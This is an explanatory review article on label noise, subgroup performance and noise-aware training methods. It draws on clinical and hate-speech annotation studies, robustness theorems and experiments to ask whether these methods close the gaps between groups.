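# Do noise-aware training algorithms remove the disparate impact of label noise on subgroup performance?

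## Label noise, subgroup error and noise-aware training

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as heart attack or no heart attack, or offensive tweet or harmless tweet. It learns from training examples, each of which pairs a description of a case (its features) with a label that names the class. Label noise means that some of those labels are wrong. Doctors miss diagnoses, paid annotators misread messages, and software makes mistakes when extracting labels from medical records. A large neural network can memorise almost any labels, right or wrong, so errors in the training data tend to reappear in its predictions.

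Noise-aware training methods try to reduce the damage that label noise does to a model. Researchers usually judge them by accuracy over the whole population, which can hide differences between groups. Label noise harms some groups more than others if the wrong labels cluster in one demographic group, or if one group is harder to learn about. A method could then restore most of the lost average accuracy and still leave one group much worse off than it would have been with correct labels.

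### Labels that are wrong more often for one group

The diagnosis of heart attacks in women is an unusually well-measured case of label noise. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood, and doctors diagnose a heart attack partly by checking whether its concentration exceeds a threshold. *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women* (Shah, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) studied 1,126 consecutive patients who came to the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh with suspected heart attacks or related conditions between August and October 2012. The hospital's standard test used a threshold of 50 ng/L for everybody, but the upper limit of the normal range is about twice as high in men (34 ng/L) as in women (16 ng/L).

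Two cardiologists reviewed every patient twice, first with the standard test's results and then with those of a more sensitive test that had a separate threshold for each sex. They counted only type 1 heart attacks, which exclude those caused by some other strain, such as anaemia or an abnormal rhythm. The count rose from 55 to 111 for women and from 117 to 131 for men. Judged by the second review, the standard test had missed about half of the heart attacks in women and about a tenth of those in men, and had produced no false positives in either sex.

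Shah and colleagues used a more sensitive test as their reference standard and had no independent way of knowing who had really had a heart attack. The patients' outcomes suggest that the extra diagnoses were real. Within a year, 25% of the women whom only the sensitive test had identified died or had another heart attack, compared with 24% of women whom both tests had identified and 4% of women without a heart attack. The data come from one hospital over three months, so the exact rates probably do not apply elsewhere. *Sex-specific cardiovascular risk factors in the UK Biobank* gives some support for the general pattern, reporting that women are under-diagnosed relative to men in a large British health database, though only as a first approximation. A classifier trained on diagnoses like Edinburgh's would be learning from wrong labels for half of the women with heart attacks.

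Human annotators make messier errors. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet. In 42.5% of ratings of tweets in African American English, workers who saw only the text judged that the tweet could offend someone. The share was 33.1% among different workers who saw the same tweets with a note about the dialect, and 30.1% when workers were asked to consider the author's likely race.

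Nobody has a clean label for these tweets, because what counts as offensive depends on who is speaking and to whom. Sap and colleagues also note that some workers may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, the labels shifted by nine points once annotators knew the dialect, so they reflect something besides the content of the tweet. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found that annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. The problem extends beyond one dataset. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2019 study in which Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five annotated Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all five.

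Labels can also be wrong because a patient was never tested. Developers of medical models often label untested patients as negative, so testing decisions affect which patients are mislabeled. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, matched emergency visits by Black and White patients at two US teaching hospitals on age, sex, complaint and urgency. White patients were 1.7 and 2.0 percentage points more likely to get a complete blood count, and 0.9 and 0.7 points more likely to get a blood culture, which doctors use to look for serious infection. Black patients were about 2 points more likely to get a troponin test. These differences in testing are small, and it is unknown how many of the untested patients were ill, so this is much weaker evidence of label error than the Edinburgh study.

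### Describing the noise

The clean label is the true class of an example, and the noisy label is whatever the data record, right or wrong. The noise rate is the probability that the two differ. A single rate leaves out which mistakes happen, so researchers use a transition matrix, a table T whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i carries the recorded label j. The Edinburgh counts give one such matrix for each sex, if one takes the sensitive test as the truth:

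| True class | Recorded as no heart attack | Recorded as heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Women, no heart attack | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Women, heart attack | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Men, no heart attack | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Men, heart attack | 0.11 | 0.89 |

Each row adds up to one. The overall noise rate depends on how many people fall in each row. It is 12.5% for women (56 wrong labels among 448) and 2.4% for men (14 among 582). Pooling the two sexes would give a miss rate of 29% for the standard test (70 of 242 heart attacks), which is wrong for both women and men.

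Theories of label noise differ mainly in what the error rate can depend on. The following scheme and its examples come largely from *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

| Noise type | What the error rate depends on | Transition matrix | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | One matrix, with the same error rate in every row | A rapid COVID test with a fixed failure rate |
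| Class-conditional | The true class | One matrix for everyone, with rows that may differ | Chest X-rays, where some diseases are easier to mistake than others |
| Group-dependent | The true class and the group | One matrix per group | Racial bias in diagnosis |
| Instance-dependent | The individual example | A separate matrix T(x) for each example x | Experimental results that rest on a statistical test |

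With more than two classes, uniform noise also means that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. Some authors call group-dependent noise "label bias". *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) lists further likely sources, including employers' ratings of CVs and US drug convictions. In some states, these convictions put Black men in prison at twenty to fifty times the rate of White men, although drug use and dealing are about equally common across races.

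Groups with identical transition matrices can have different noise rates. Suppose a test misses 30% of cases in both groups and gives no false positives. If the disease affects 20% of one group and 5% of the other, then 6% of the labels in the first group are wrong and 1.5% in the second.

Group-dependent noise, as theorists define it, assumes that errors are random within each group and class. The Edinburgh errors were not random in this way, because the women whom the standard test missed had moderately raised troponin, below 50 ng/L. The noise was therefore instance-dependent, and the matrix for each sex is a summary of it. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, suggests that error rates may be higher for rare kinds of example, because people find them harder to recognise. Modellers mostly keep to the simpler assumptions because they have a chance of estimating a single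 matrix, or one per group.

### Measuring the harm to a group

A group's error rate is the share of its members that the model misclassifies, and its accuracy is one minus the error rate. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the model classifies as positive. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it classifies as negative.

These measures can give different answers about which group is worse off. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on a widely used collection of about 25,000 tweets. It was more accurate on tweets in African American English (94.3%) than on tweets in White-aligned English (87.5%), but it also wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% for White-aligned English. This is probably because most tweets in the collection are labeled offensive, especially those in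 African American English, so a classifier that flags nearly all of them scores well. All four figures are calculated from the recorded labels, whose correctness is in doubt.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. For this classifier, it would be 87.5%, on White-aligned tweets. Improving it would mean raising accuracy on those tweets, which would not directly help the people whose harmless tweets the classifier flags.

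Many models output a risk score between 0 and 1, and a decision-maker then chooses a cut-off. Such a score is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the people with a score of 0.20 turn out to be positive. A weaker requirement is sufficiency: the same score should mean the same true probability in every group, even if that probability is not equal to the score. The sufficiency gap measures how far a model falls short of this. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, define it for several classes at once. With two classes, and in its simplest form, the gap for group g is the average over scores s of

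|P(Y = 1 | s) − P(Y = 1 | s, g)|,

where Y = 1 means that the person is truly positive. The overall gap is the average over groups.

The Edinburgh rates show how this gap can go unnoticed. If a model is perfectly calibrated to the recorded diagnoses in both sexes, 20% of women with a score of 0.20 have a recorded heart attack. Only half of women's heart attacks are recorded, so about 40% of these women truly had one, assuming for simplicity that cases were missed at random within each sex. Among men with the same score, the true figure is about 22%. The sufficiency gap measured on the recorded labels is therefore zero, even though the clean labels show that a woman's risk is nearly twice that of a man with the same score.

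A group gap is the difference between groups in any of these measures. Some of it would exist even with perfect labels, because groups differ in size and in how hard their cases are. The clean gap is the gap when the same model is trained on clean labels, and the noise-induced gap is the gap after training on noisy labels minus the clean gap. In an invented example, a model trained on clean labels errs on 8% of men and 10% of women, and training on noisy labels raises these rates to 11% and 18%. The clean gap is 2 points, the gap under noise is 7, and the noise-induced gap is 5. If a noise-aware method lowers the error rates to 9% and 14%, it recovers more than half of the lost average accuracy, assuming equal numbers of men and women, but the gap is still 5 points, 3 of which are noise-induced.

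### Noise-aware training methods

Ordinary training picks the model with the smallest average loss on the recorded labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. Noise-aware methods alter the loss, the labels or the choice of examples. Zhang and colleagues point out that the standard methods are all group-blind, meaning that they don't use group membership. If these methods narrow a gap between groups, they do so as a by-product.

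Loss correction puts the transition matrix, T, into the loss. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) applied two versions of it to deep networks. Backward correction multiplies the vector of losses, one for each possible label, by the inverse of T. With the matrix for Edinburgh women, a recorded negative keeps its ordinary loss, while a recorded heart attack gets 2.02 times the loss for "heart attack" minus 1.02 times the loss for "no heart attack". The extra weight compensates for unrecorded heart attacks, and on average the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. The men's matrix would give a weight of 1.12 instead of 2.02, and a group-blind correction, which would use the pooled matrix, would give everyone 1.41.

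Forward correction changes the prediction instead. If the model gives a woman a 40% chance of a heart attack, the method multiplies by T to get a 20% chance that her record will show one, and compares that 20% with the record. Patrini and colleagues found that this version worked better in practice, partly because it avoids inverting T. Both versions assume class-conditional noise and a known T. Where T is unknown, Patrini and colleagues estimate it from "perfect examples", cases that belong to their class beyond doubt. A network trained on the noisy labels gives each such case a probability for every label, and they use those probabilities as one row of T. They report that this estimate is the weak point of the procedure.

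Robust losses, such as the mean absolute error, need no matrix. For a classifier, the mean absolute error is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. Its sum over all possible labels is the same whatever the model predicts, so under uniform noise (below a 50% rate, with two classes) the best model on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones. However, learning is slow because the mean absolute error weights all examples equally, while cross-entropy weights each example by 1/p in each update and so concentrates on labels the model gives low probability. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, tried both losses on clean data from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Cross-entropy exceeded 39% accuracy after 7 passes through the data, while the mean absolute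 error had not reached that level after 2,000.

Generalised cross-entropy is a compromise between cross-entropy and mean absolute error. Its loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. It approaches cross-entropy as q goes to 0 and equals the mean absolute error, up to a constant factor, at q = 1. For an example with p = 0.01, cross-entropy gives a weight of 100, generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 gives about 4, and the mean absolute error gives 1. The low weight is useful if the label is wrong, but an unusual example with a correct label gets the same low weight, and small groups may have more of these examples.

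Peer loss also avoids estimating noise rates before training. Liu and Guo (2019), in *Peer Loss Functions*, take the ordinary loss on an example and subtract the loss on a mismatched pair, which combines one random example's features with another's recorded label. A model that always predicts the most common label does equally well on real and mismatched pairs, so it gains nothing. Liu and Guo assume that errors depend only on the true class and that the two error rates add up to less than one. Under those conditions, the expected peer loss on noisy labels is a fixed multiple of the expected peer loss on clean labels, so the same model minimises both. When one class is more common than the other, the subtracted term needs a weight whose ideal value depends on the noise rates. Liu and Guo tune this weight on held-out data.

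Label smoothing is the simplest method here. It takes a share α of each label's weight and spreads it evenly over all classes. With two classes and α = 0.2, the recorded class gets 0.9 and the other gets 0.1. The method uses no information about the noise and treats every example alike. Its value against noise is disputed. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) cites a 2020 claim by Lukasik and colleagues that smoothing has a label-correcting effect, and a later finding by Wei and colleagues that at high noise rates it smooths the predictions too much and can do harm.

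Early-learning regularisation, which Sheng Liu and colleagues published in 2020, uses the fact that a network tends to fit correctly labelled examples before it memorises wrong labels. The method keeps a running average of the model's predictions for each training example and adds a term to the loss that holds later predictions close to that average. It needs no transition matrix, but it relies on the early predictions being mostly right, including for examples with wrong labels.

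Sample selection starts from a similar idea, that a high loss is a sign of a wrong label. Co-teaching (2018) trains two networks, each on the examples in a batch that have the lowest loss under the other network. An estimate of the noise rate determines how many examples to keep. DivideMix (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) keeps the suspect examples but replaces their recorded labels with pseudo-labels, which the networks predict themselves. Neither method needs a transition matrix, but both may discard or replace correct labels in a group where those labels have high losses for other reasons.

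Most of these methods date from 2016 to 2020, and several are still standard baselines. Zhang and colleagues tested their own 2025 method on top of cross-entropy, forward and backward correction, generalised cross-entropy, peer loss, early-learning regularisation and DMI, a 2019 loss based on the information shared by predictions and recorded labels. In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the original generalised cross-entropy, which is hard to optimise and can underfit complex datasets. Zhang and colleagues did not include co-teaching or DivideMix among their baselines, but they mention that both have done well in practice under instance-dependent noise, for which no general guarantee exists.

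## What robustness guarantees promise to each group

"Removing the disparate impact of label noise" can mean several things, and a method can achieve one of them without the others. Suppose that 90% of a population belongs to a majority group and 10% to a minority. A developer trains the same model on clean labels, then on noisy labels in the ordinary way, then on noisy labels with a noise-aware method. In this invented example the errors come out as follows, with gaps in percentage points:

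| Training | Majority error | Minority error | Overall error | Group gap | Noise-induced gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 5% | 8% | 5.3% | 3 | 0 |
| Noisy labels, ordinary | 12% | 20% | 12.8% | 8 | 5 |
| Noisy labels, noise-aware | 6% | 20% | 7.4% | 14 | 11 |

The noise-aware method removed 5.4 of the 7.5 points that label noise added to overall error. But all of the improvement was in the majority group, so the gap in error between the groups grew from 8 points to 14. Overall error doesn't reveal the wider gap because a point of error in the majority counts nine times as much as a point in the minority.

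One possible standard is equal errors in both groups, which is a lot to demand of a method designed only to undo wrong labels. Noise-aware training fails it here, but so does training on perfect labels. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) explains why such gaps can be unavoidable. It splits a group's error into bias (the model class is too inflexible to fit the group), variance (the result depends on which examples were in the training set) and "noise", which in that paper means the error that even the best possible model would make because the features don't fully determine the label. If this noise differs between groups, no model can equalise the errors on average without extra information or more bias or variance than the best model has.

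A more modest standard requires the gap to return to its clean value, 3 points in the example. The noise-induced gap would then be zero, but it rose from 5 points under ordinary training to 11 under noise-aware training. This standard fits the question best because it counts only the harm caused by label noise. However, errors of 19% for the majority and 22% for the minority would also meet it, even though both groups would be worse off than under ordinary training. The gap is therefore informative only alongside each group's error.

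A third standard is equal sensitivity, which requires noise to change each group's results by the same amount. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, flipped labels at random and recorded the percentage change in each group's calibration error. We can apply their approach to the error rates in the example. Under ordinary training, noise raised the majority's error by 140% and the minority's by 150%, so it seems to have affected both groups about equally. The noise-aware method cut the majority's increase to 20% but left the minority's at 150%.

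If sensitivity to noise is measured in percentage points, equal sensitivity means a noise-induced gap of zero. If it is measured as a percentage of the clean error, the two standards can give different results. For example, if noise raises one group's error from 5% to 7.5% and another's from 8% to 12%, both errors rise by 50%, but the gap between them grows from 3 points to 4.5. Percentages can also make a trivial change look large in a group whose clean error is close to zero.

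### Why loss correction works on average

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved the basic result for two classes. Let a be the probability that a true positive carries a negative label, and b the probability that a true negative carries a positive one, with a + b less than 1. For some fixed prediction, write ℓ₊ for the ordinary loss if the label is positive and ℓ₋ for the loss if it is negative. The corrected losses are:

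- for a recorded positive, [(1 − b)ℓ₊ − aℓ₋] / (1 − a − b)
- for a recorded negative, [(1 − a)ℓ₋ − bℓ₊] / (1 − a − b)

Now take an example that is truly positive. Its recorded label is positive with probability 1 − a and negative with probability a, so its expected corrected loss is

{(1 − a)[(1 − b)ℓ₊ − aℓ₋] + a[(1 − a)ℓ₋ − bℓ₊]} / (1 − a − b).

The two terms in ℓ₋ cancel. The coefficient of ℓ₊ is (1 − a)(1 − b) − ab = 1 − a − b, which cancels with the denominator and leaves ℓ₊, the loss on the clean label. The same steps work for a true negative.

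If the Edinburgh miss rate for women is rounded to one half, a woman who had a heart attack is equally likely to get a corrected loss of 2ℓ₊ − ℓ₋ or ℓ₋, which average to ℓ₊.

The calculation uses no other examples, so the guarantee holds for each prediction separately. It therefore also holds for the average over any group of people, as long as a and b are right for that group. Patrini and colleagues proved the same for backward correction with any number of classes. Their guarantee for forward correction is weaker. The corrected loss of a given model need not equal its clean loss, but the best model is the same under both losses, provided that the network is flexible enough to represent it.

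These results concern expected values, but a developer has only a finite sample. Natarajan and colleagues also bounded how much the trained model's clean loss can exceed that of the best model in its class. The bound shrinks as the sample grows, but one of its terms grows with the flexibility of the model class, and label noise multiplies that term by up to 1/(1 − a − b). With the Edinburgh rates, this multiplier is about 2 for women and 1.1 for men. The guarantee is therefore weaker for the group with worse labels, even when the correction uses exactly the right matrix.

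### Symmetric losses and uniform noise

The guarantee for robust losses relies instead on symmetry. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) defines a loss as symmetric if its values for all possible labels add up to a constant C, whatever the model predicts. Mean absolute error meets this condition, but cross-entropy does not.

Suppose there are k classes and uniform noise at rate η, and let R be a model's average loss on clean labels. With probability 1 − η the recorded label is right, which contributes R. Otherwise it is one of the k − 1 wrong labels, each equally likely, and the losses on those labels add up to C minus the loss on the right one. So

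noisy loss = (1 − η)R + η(C − R)/(k − 1) = ηC/(k − 1) + [1 − ηk/(k − 1)]R.

The first term is the same for every model. The bracket is positive as long as η is below (k − 1)/k, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. Any change to the model that lowers the noisy loss then also lowers the clean loss, so the same model minimises both.

The error rate is itself a symmetric loss, since with two classes every prediction is wrong for exactly one of the two labels. In theory, uniform noise therefore does not harm a learner that ignores it and minimises errors on the recorded labels. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) call this property immunity in *Label Noise*. Olmin and Lindsten (2021) found much the same for cross-entropy in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*. If wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes and the noise rate stays below the same limit,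 the most likely recorded label for any example is also its most likely true label, even if the noise rate varies between examples. With enough data and a flexible enough model, cross-entropy then leads to the same decisions as it would on clean labels.

If data are unlimited, the model is flexible and training succeeds, uniform label noise causes no gap in accuracy under ordinary training, so a noise-aware method has none to remove. Any gap that uniform noise causes in an experiment must come from limited data, an inflexible model or imperfect training. Patrini and colleagues accept that very flexible models should not, in principle, need loss correction in this setting, but defend it as helpful when data are finite.

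The guarantee for symmetric losses also covers only the predicted class. With two classes, the best model under mean absolute error gives a score of 1 to everyone whose true probability is above a half, so patients at 55% and 95% get the same score. If one group has more patients near 55%, a score of 1 corresponds to a lower average true probability in that group, and the sufficiency gap is positive even with clean labels.

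Training with cross-entropy on noisy labels also gives the wrong probabilities, but uniform noise distorts them in the same way in every group. With 20% noise, a true probability of 90% becomes 74%. Zhang and colleagues proved that if every group has the same invertible transition matrix, a score with no sufficiency gap on the recorded labels has none on the true labels either. In theory, then, a developer who cares about sufficiency has a better reason to use cross-entropy than mean absolute error when the noise is uniform.

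For other kinds of noise, symmetric losses need much stricter conditions. With class-conditional noise, Ghosh and colleagues require that in every class the right label is more common than any particular wrong one. This condition fails by one patient for women with heart attacks in Edinburgh, with 55 diagnoses recorded and 56 missed. The theorem also requires a model with zero loss on clean data, which would make no errors in any group and so leave no gap between groups. The theorem therefore cannot apply to the invented example, where clean training still gives error rates of 5% and 8%. Ghosh and colleagues call the zero-loss condition restrictive, though they report that symmetric losses did well in experiments where it may not have held.

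### From the whole population to each group

Most of these theorems are about the average over a population, and a small average loss can be a large loss for a few people. Zhu and colleagues measure how much of the clean signal survives in the noisy labels for each example. With two classes, the signal is zero wherever the noise changes which class is more likely, for instance by lowering the chance of a positive label from 80% to 40%. If the signal is too weak for a share ε of the population, no method that learns from noisy labels alone can guarantee an excess error below ε/2, and ordinary training comes close to the best possible guarantee. If that share is the 10% minority, no such method can guarantee less than 5 points of excess error overall, which is 50 points within the minority, as bad as tossing a coin.

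To turn "robust overall" into "robust for every group", one needs an argument with four premises:

1. The noise model is right in each group.
2. Each group has enough data for its average training loss to be close to the expected value.
3. The model class is rich enough to contain a model that makes the best prediction for everybody.
4. Training reaches the intended minimum, meaning the minimum of the expected loss.

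The argument for loss correction is that if the noise model is right in a group, the expected corrected loss of any given model equals its clean loss in that group. With enough data from the group, the average corrected loss over its noisy training examples is close to that clean loss, so training on noisy labels amounts to training on clean ones. If the model class is rich, reaching the minimum doesn't require raising one group's loss to lower another's, and successful training finds that minimum. Apart from ties, the resulting model makes the same predictions as one trained on clean labels under the same conditions, so it also makes the same mistakes about the same people.

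In the example, a noise-aware method that works perfectly returns the errors to 5% and 8%. Noise no longer affects either group's error or the gap between them, but the 3-point gap that exists without noise remains, so the method still fails the standard of equal errors.

Using a single noise matrix for everyone violates the premise about the noise model whenever error rates differ between groups, as they did in Edinburgh. The premise about data is hardest to meet for a small group.

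Only some methods need a rich model class. With backward correction, or with a symmetric loss under uniform noise, the expected noisy loss tracks the clean loss for every model. The best model in a limited class is therefore the same under noisy and clean labels, and the noise-induced gap can vanish, although an inflexible model may have a larger clean gap. Forward correction and ordinary training do need a rich class. Patrini and colleagues cite a result that even mild uniform noise can bring a linear classifier close to guessing.

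Training may not succeed even in simple cases. Olmin and Lindsten trained small networks on images of handwritten digits with uniform label noise of 0%, 30% and 50%. With cross-entropy, the networks memorised nearly all the recorded labels within 500 passes through the data, and their accuracy on clean test images fell when the labels were noisy. Networks trained with mean absolute error from random starting weights kept high accuracy, consistent with the theorem.

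Olmin and Lindsten then repeated the mean absolute error runs, starting from the weights of the cross-entropy networks. This time the networks overfitted and reached a lower training loss than the randomly started ones, which had evidently been stuck in a local minimum. The theorem is about the global minimum, but the randomly started networks were robust because their training stopped short of it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect both groups to share this robustness equally.

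Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, proved that under mild conditions only one convex loss is symmetric. This "unhinged" loss is the average of the model's raw scores for all classes minus the score for the recorded class. Convexity rules out poor local minima with respect to the scores, but they can still occur with respect to a deep network's weights, which determine the scores in a complicated way. The unhinged loss also achieves its robustness by keeping a strong influence for examples that the model already classifies correctly, which could work against a group that the model is slow to learn.

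*Label Noise* (Toner and Storkey, 2023) demonstrates a related problem with forward correction, using two perfectly separable classes and 40% uniform noise. A model that predicts the true classes with certainty and applies the correct noise rate has an average loss of 0.673 on the recorded labels. A network trained with forward correction can reach 0.511 by fitting every recorded label, right or wrong. The intended model therefore doesn't have the lowest training loss, even though the noise model is exactly right.

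Toner and Storkey's remedy is to stop the average training loss from falling below a floor estimated from the noise rate. This helps overall accuracy, but the average can again hide memorisation in a small group. For example, if a network had memorised the entire 10% minority, with a loss of 0.511, and had a loss of 0.691 on the majority, its average loss would still be at the floor of 0.673.

### Networks that memorise their labels

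Liu's "memorization paradox" is a more basic objection to the proof for loss correction. The proof averages over the labels an example might have received while keeping the prediction fixed. This is valid if, given the true class, the prediction doesn't depend on the recorded label. But a network that has memorised its training data predicts whatever label it saw, so the prediction changes with the label.

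At the Edinburgh rates, a model that has memorised the records gets a lower corrected loss than a perfect model on the women who really had heart attacks. Only half of these women have a heart attack on record. The corrected loss is 2ℓ₊ − ℓ₋ for a recorded heart attack and ℓ₋ for a recorded negative. In this example, a wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0. A perfect model predicts a heart attack for all of these women, so its corrected loss is −1 on the recorded half and +1 on the other half. The average is 0, which is its true error. The model that has memorised the records also gets −1 on the recorded half, but it predicts "no heart attack" for the other half, as recorded, and gets 0 there. Its average is −0.5, although it is wrong about half of the women.

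The corrected training loss is thus lower for the memorising model than for the perfect one. The same calculation for men gives the memorising model a loss of −0.11 and a true error of 11%, so memorising lowers the loss more in the group with more wrong labels. Cross-entropy makes the problem worse because the subtracted term grows without limit as a network becomes certain of a recorded heart attack, so the corrected loss can keep falling forever.

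The mathematics still holds despite this objection. Natarajan and colleagues' finite-sample bound allows for a model chosen after seeing the noisy labels, because it covers the largest gap between training loss and expected loss across the whole model class. But for a network that can fit any set of labels, that gap is so large that the bound is of little use. The objection is that two of the premises conflict, because a richer model class needs more data from each group. Liu only conjectures that the paradox explains some inconsistent results in earlier experiments.

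The usual defence is to stop training early. Olmin and Lindsten describe training as a path that first approaches the intended model and later drifts away into overfitting, and note that early stopping relies on the path passing close to that model. With two groups, it would have to pass close for both at the same time, which seems unlikely if one group is much smaller. Liu proved that loss correction has a substantial chance of doing worse than plain memorisation on kinds of example that appear only a few times.

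## Tests with the same noise rate in every group

With unlimited data, a flexible model and successful training, uniform label noise would leave the accuracy gap between groups unchanged. Real training never fully meets these conditions, so only experiments can show how large a gap the noise causes and how much of it a noise-aware method removes. A complete test needs three models for the same task: one trained on clean labels, one trained on noisy labels in the ordinary way, and one trained on the same noisy labels with the noise-aware method. Most experiments so far lack at least one of these models.

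### How much ordinary training harms the minority

Adebayo and colleagues first measured the damage from label noise under ordinary training. They used six prediction tasks: four on Californian census records (two on income, one on employment and one on public health insurance), one on credit default and one on toxic online comments. In each task they flipped a share of the training labels at random, regardless of group, and left the test labels unchanged. They trained logistic regressions, boosted decision trees and neural networks on the noisy labels. The "majority" was the largest demographic group in each dataset and the "minority" was the smallest.

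Their main measure was expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts a group's predictions into ten bins by the model's confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were right, and averages the differences, giving fuller bins more weight. If a model is 90% confident on average in one bin and right 84% of the time, the difference for that bin is 6 points.

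Flipping labels changed the minority's calibration error by a larger percentage than the majority's in every task, and flipping 5% of them could be enough for a marked change. On average, the percentage change was 1.5 times as large for the minority, although this average seems to include companion tests in which Adebayo and colleagues flipped test labels instead. Models with many parameters were less sensitive than small ones, which fits the theory that ordinary training can withstand uniform noise only if the model class is rich.

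Adebayo and colleagues conjecture that noise makes patterns harder to learn in a group that already had few examples. They also suggest that the majority has a smaller proportion of wrong labels, but uniform flipping gives both groups the same proportion on average. The majority has an advantage because it has more correct labels left.

Group size may not explain the whole difference, because uniform noise can harm calibration unequally even with unlimited data. Suppose the noise rate is η and a model fits the noisy labels perfectly. Someone whose true probability of a positive label is p then gets the score

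p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = p + η(1 − 2p),

which is wrong by η|1 − 2p|. With 10% noise, a true probability of 95% becomes 86%, an error of 9 points, while a true probability of 60% becomes 58%, an error of only 2. So a group with many clear-cut cases loses more calibration than a group with many borderline cases, whatever their sizes, and a minority could be on either side of this.

The factor of 1.5 also compares percentage changes, so it is weaker evidence about the size of the noise-induced gap in points.

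In *Analysis of Performance and Fairness of Classification Algorithms*, Vargas and Delgadillo (2026) flipped up to 40% of the labels in four datasets, trained three standard classifiers, and averaged the group gaps in false positive rate and true positive rate (the share of actual positives that a model finds). This average mostly fell or stayed about the same as noise increased, which seems to contradict the result above. However, they added the noise before splitting the data, so their test labels were as noisy as their training labels, and their result is weak evidence about gaps measured against clean labels. They also warn that the measure may be insensitive to noise and could make a model look fairer than it is.

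### The noise-aware test

Adebayo and colleagues then asked whether noise-aware training makes groups less sensitive to label error. For this test they switched to CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, which they converted into a two-class problem. They created two artificial groups by inverting some of the images, and they describe the smaller group as 30% of the data. They flipped labels as before and trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, with three methods:

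- DivideMix, which replaces suspect labels with the networks' own predictions
- MEIDTM, a 2022 method that estimates a transition matrix for each example
- a robust loss from the work of Ghosh and colleagues

The majority group's calibration held up well when fewer than 25% of labels were wrong and became more sensitive to noise above 30%. The minority group's calibration suffered even at low noise rates. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that noise-aware methods are more effective for larger groups, and point to similar findings about other techniques, such as pruning a network or training it to protect privacy.

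The experiment shows that these methods can leave a difference between groups, but not how much of the difference they removed, because Adebayo and colleagues describe no ordinary training on the inverted images. Their ordinary-training results come from other datasets and mostly from other kinds of model, so they can't serve as the baseline.

Suppose, for example, that with 10% noise, ordinary training raises calibration error by 60% in the majority and 200% in the minority, and that a noise-aware method cuts these increases to 5% and 50%. The majority would look resilient and the minority sensitive, which is the pattern Adebayo and colleagues found. Yet the method would have removed three-quarters of the minority's extra error and narrowed the gap between the groups from 140 percentage points to 45. The same pattern would appear if the method had not helped the minority at all.

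The way they built the groups also causes problems. They report inverting 35% of the images in one class and 65% in the other. If the classes are equal in size, half of all images are inverted, so it is unclear which images form the 30% minority. Inversion also becomes a clue to the class. A model that used only this clue would be right 65% of the time and wrong on every image where the clue is misleading. If the minority contains many such images, its sensitivity to noise may be due to the misleading clue as much as to its size. Real groups often differ in this way too, so the design isn't unrealistic, but it doesn't separate the two possible causes.

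Calibration is also an awkward measure for the robust loss. A model that fully minimises the mean absolute error is certain of every prediction, so its calibration error equals its error rate, even if all the labels are clean. Adebayo and colleagues report that the majority's accuracy held up at low noise rates and that the minority's other measures, including the error rate, got steadily worse. But they present these results mostly as curves, for a single artificial dataset, and give no effect sizes in the text. The rest of their paper is about finding and correcting the labels that most affect a group's calibration.

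### Methods with opposite effects

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data via Fairness Regularizer*, did compare noise-aware methods with ordinary training on the same noisy data, and for many more groups. They used CIFAR-100, whose 100 narrow classes belong to 20 broad ones, such as "aquatic mammals", which includes beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales. Their models had to predict the broad class, and each narrow class served as a sub-population. They made the largest sub-population 100 times the size of the smallest. If the largest kept all 500 of its training images, the smallest would have had 5. Across the whole training set, 25.6% of labels were wrong, but the rate in particular sub-populations may have been higher or lower. The test images had clean labels and were equally divided among the sub-populations.

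Label smoothing and peer loss tended to have opposite effects on the same images with the same wrong labels. Label smoothing reduced accuracy to almost zero on sub-populations where ordinary training scored below 50%, and raised it on the others. Peer loss tended to lower accuracy where ordinary training scored above 50%.

This suggests that noise-aware methods don't always favour the majority. Label smoothing gives the largest gains to sub-populations that are already well served, but peer loss does not. Both methods are noise-aware and group-blind, so a developer can't infer a method's effect on a small group from either property.

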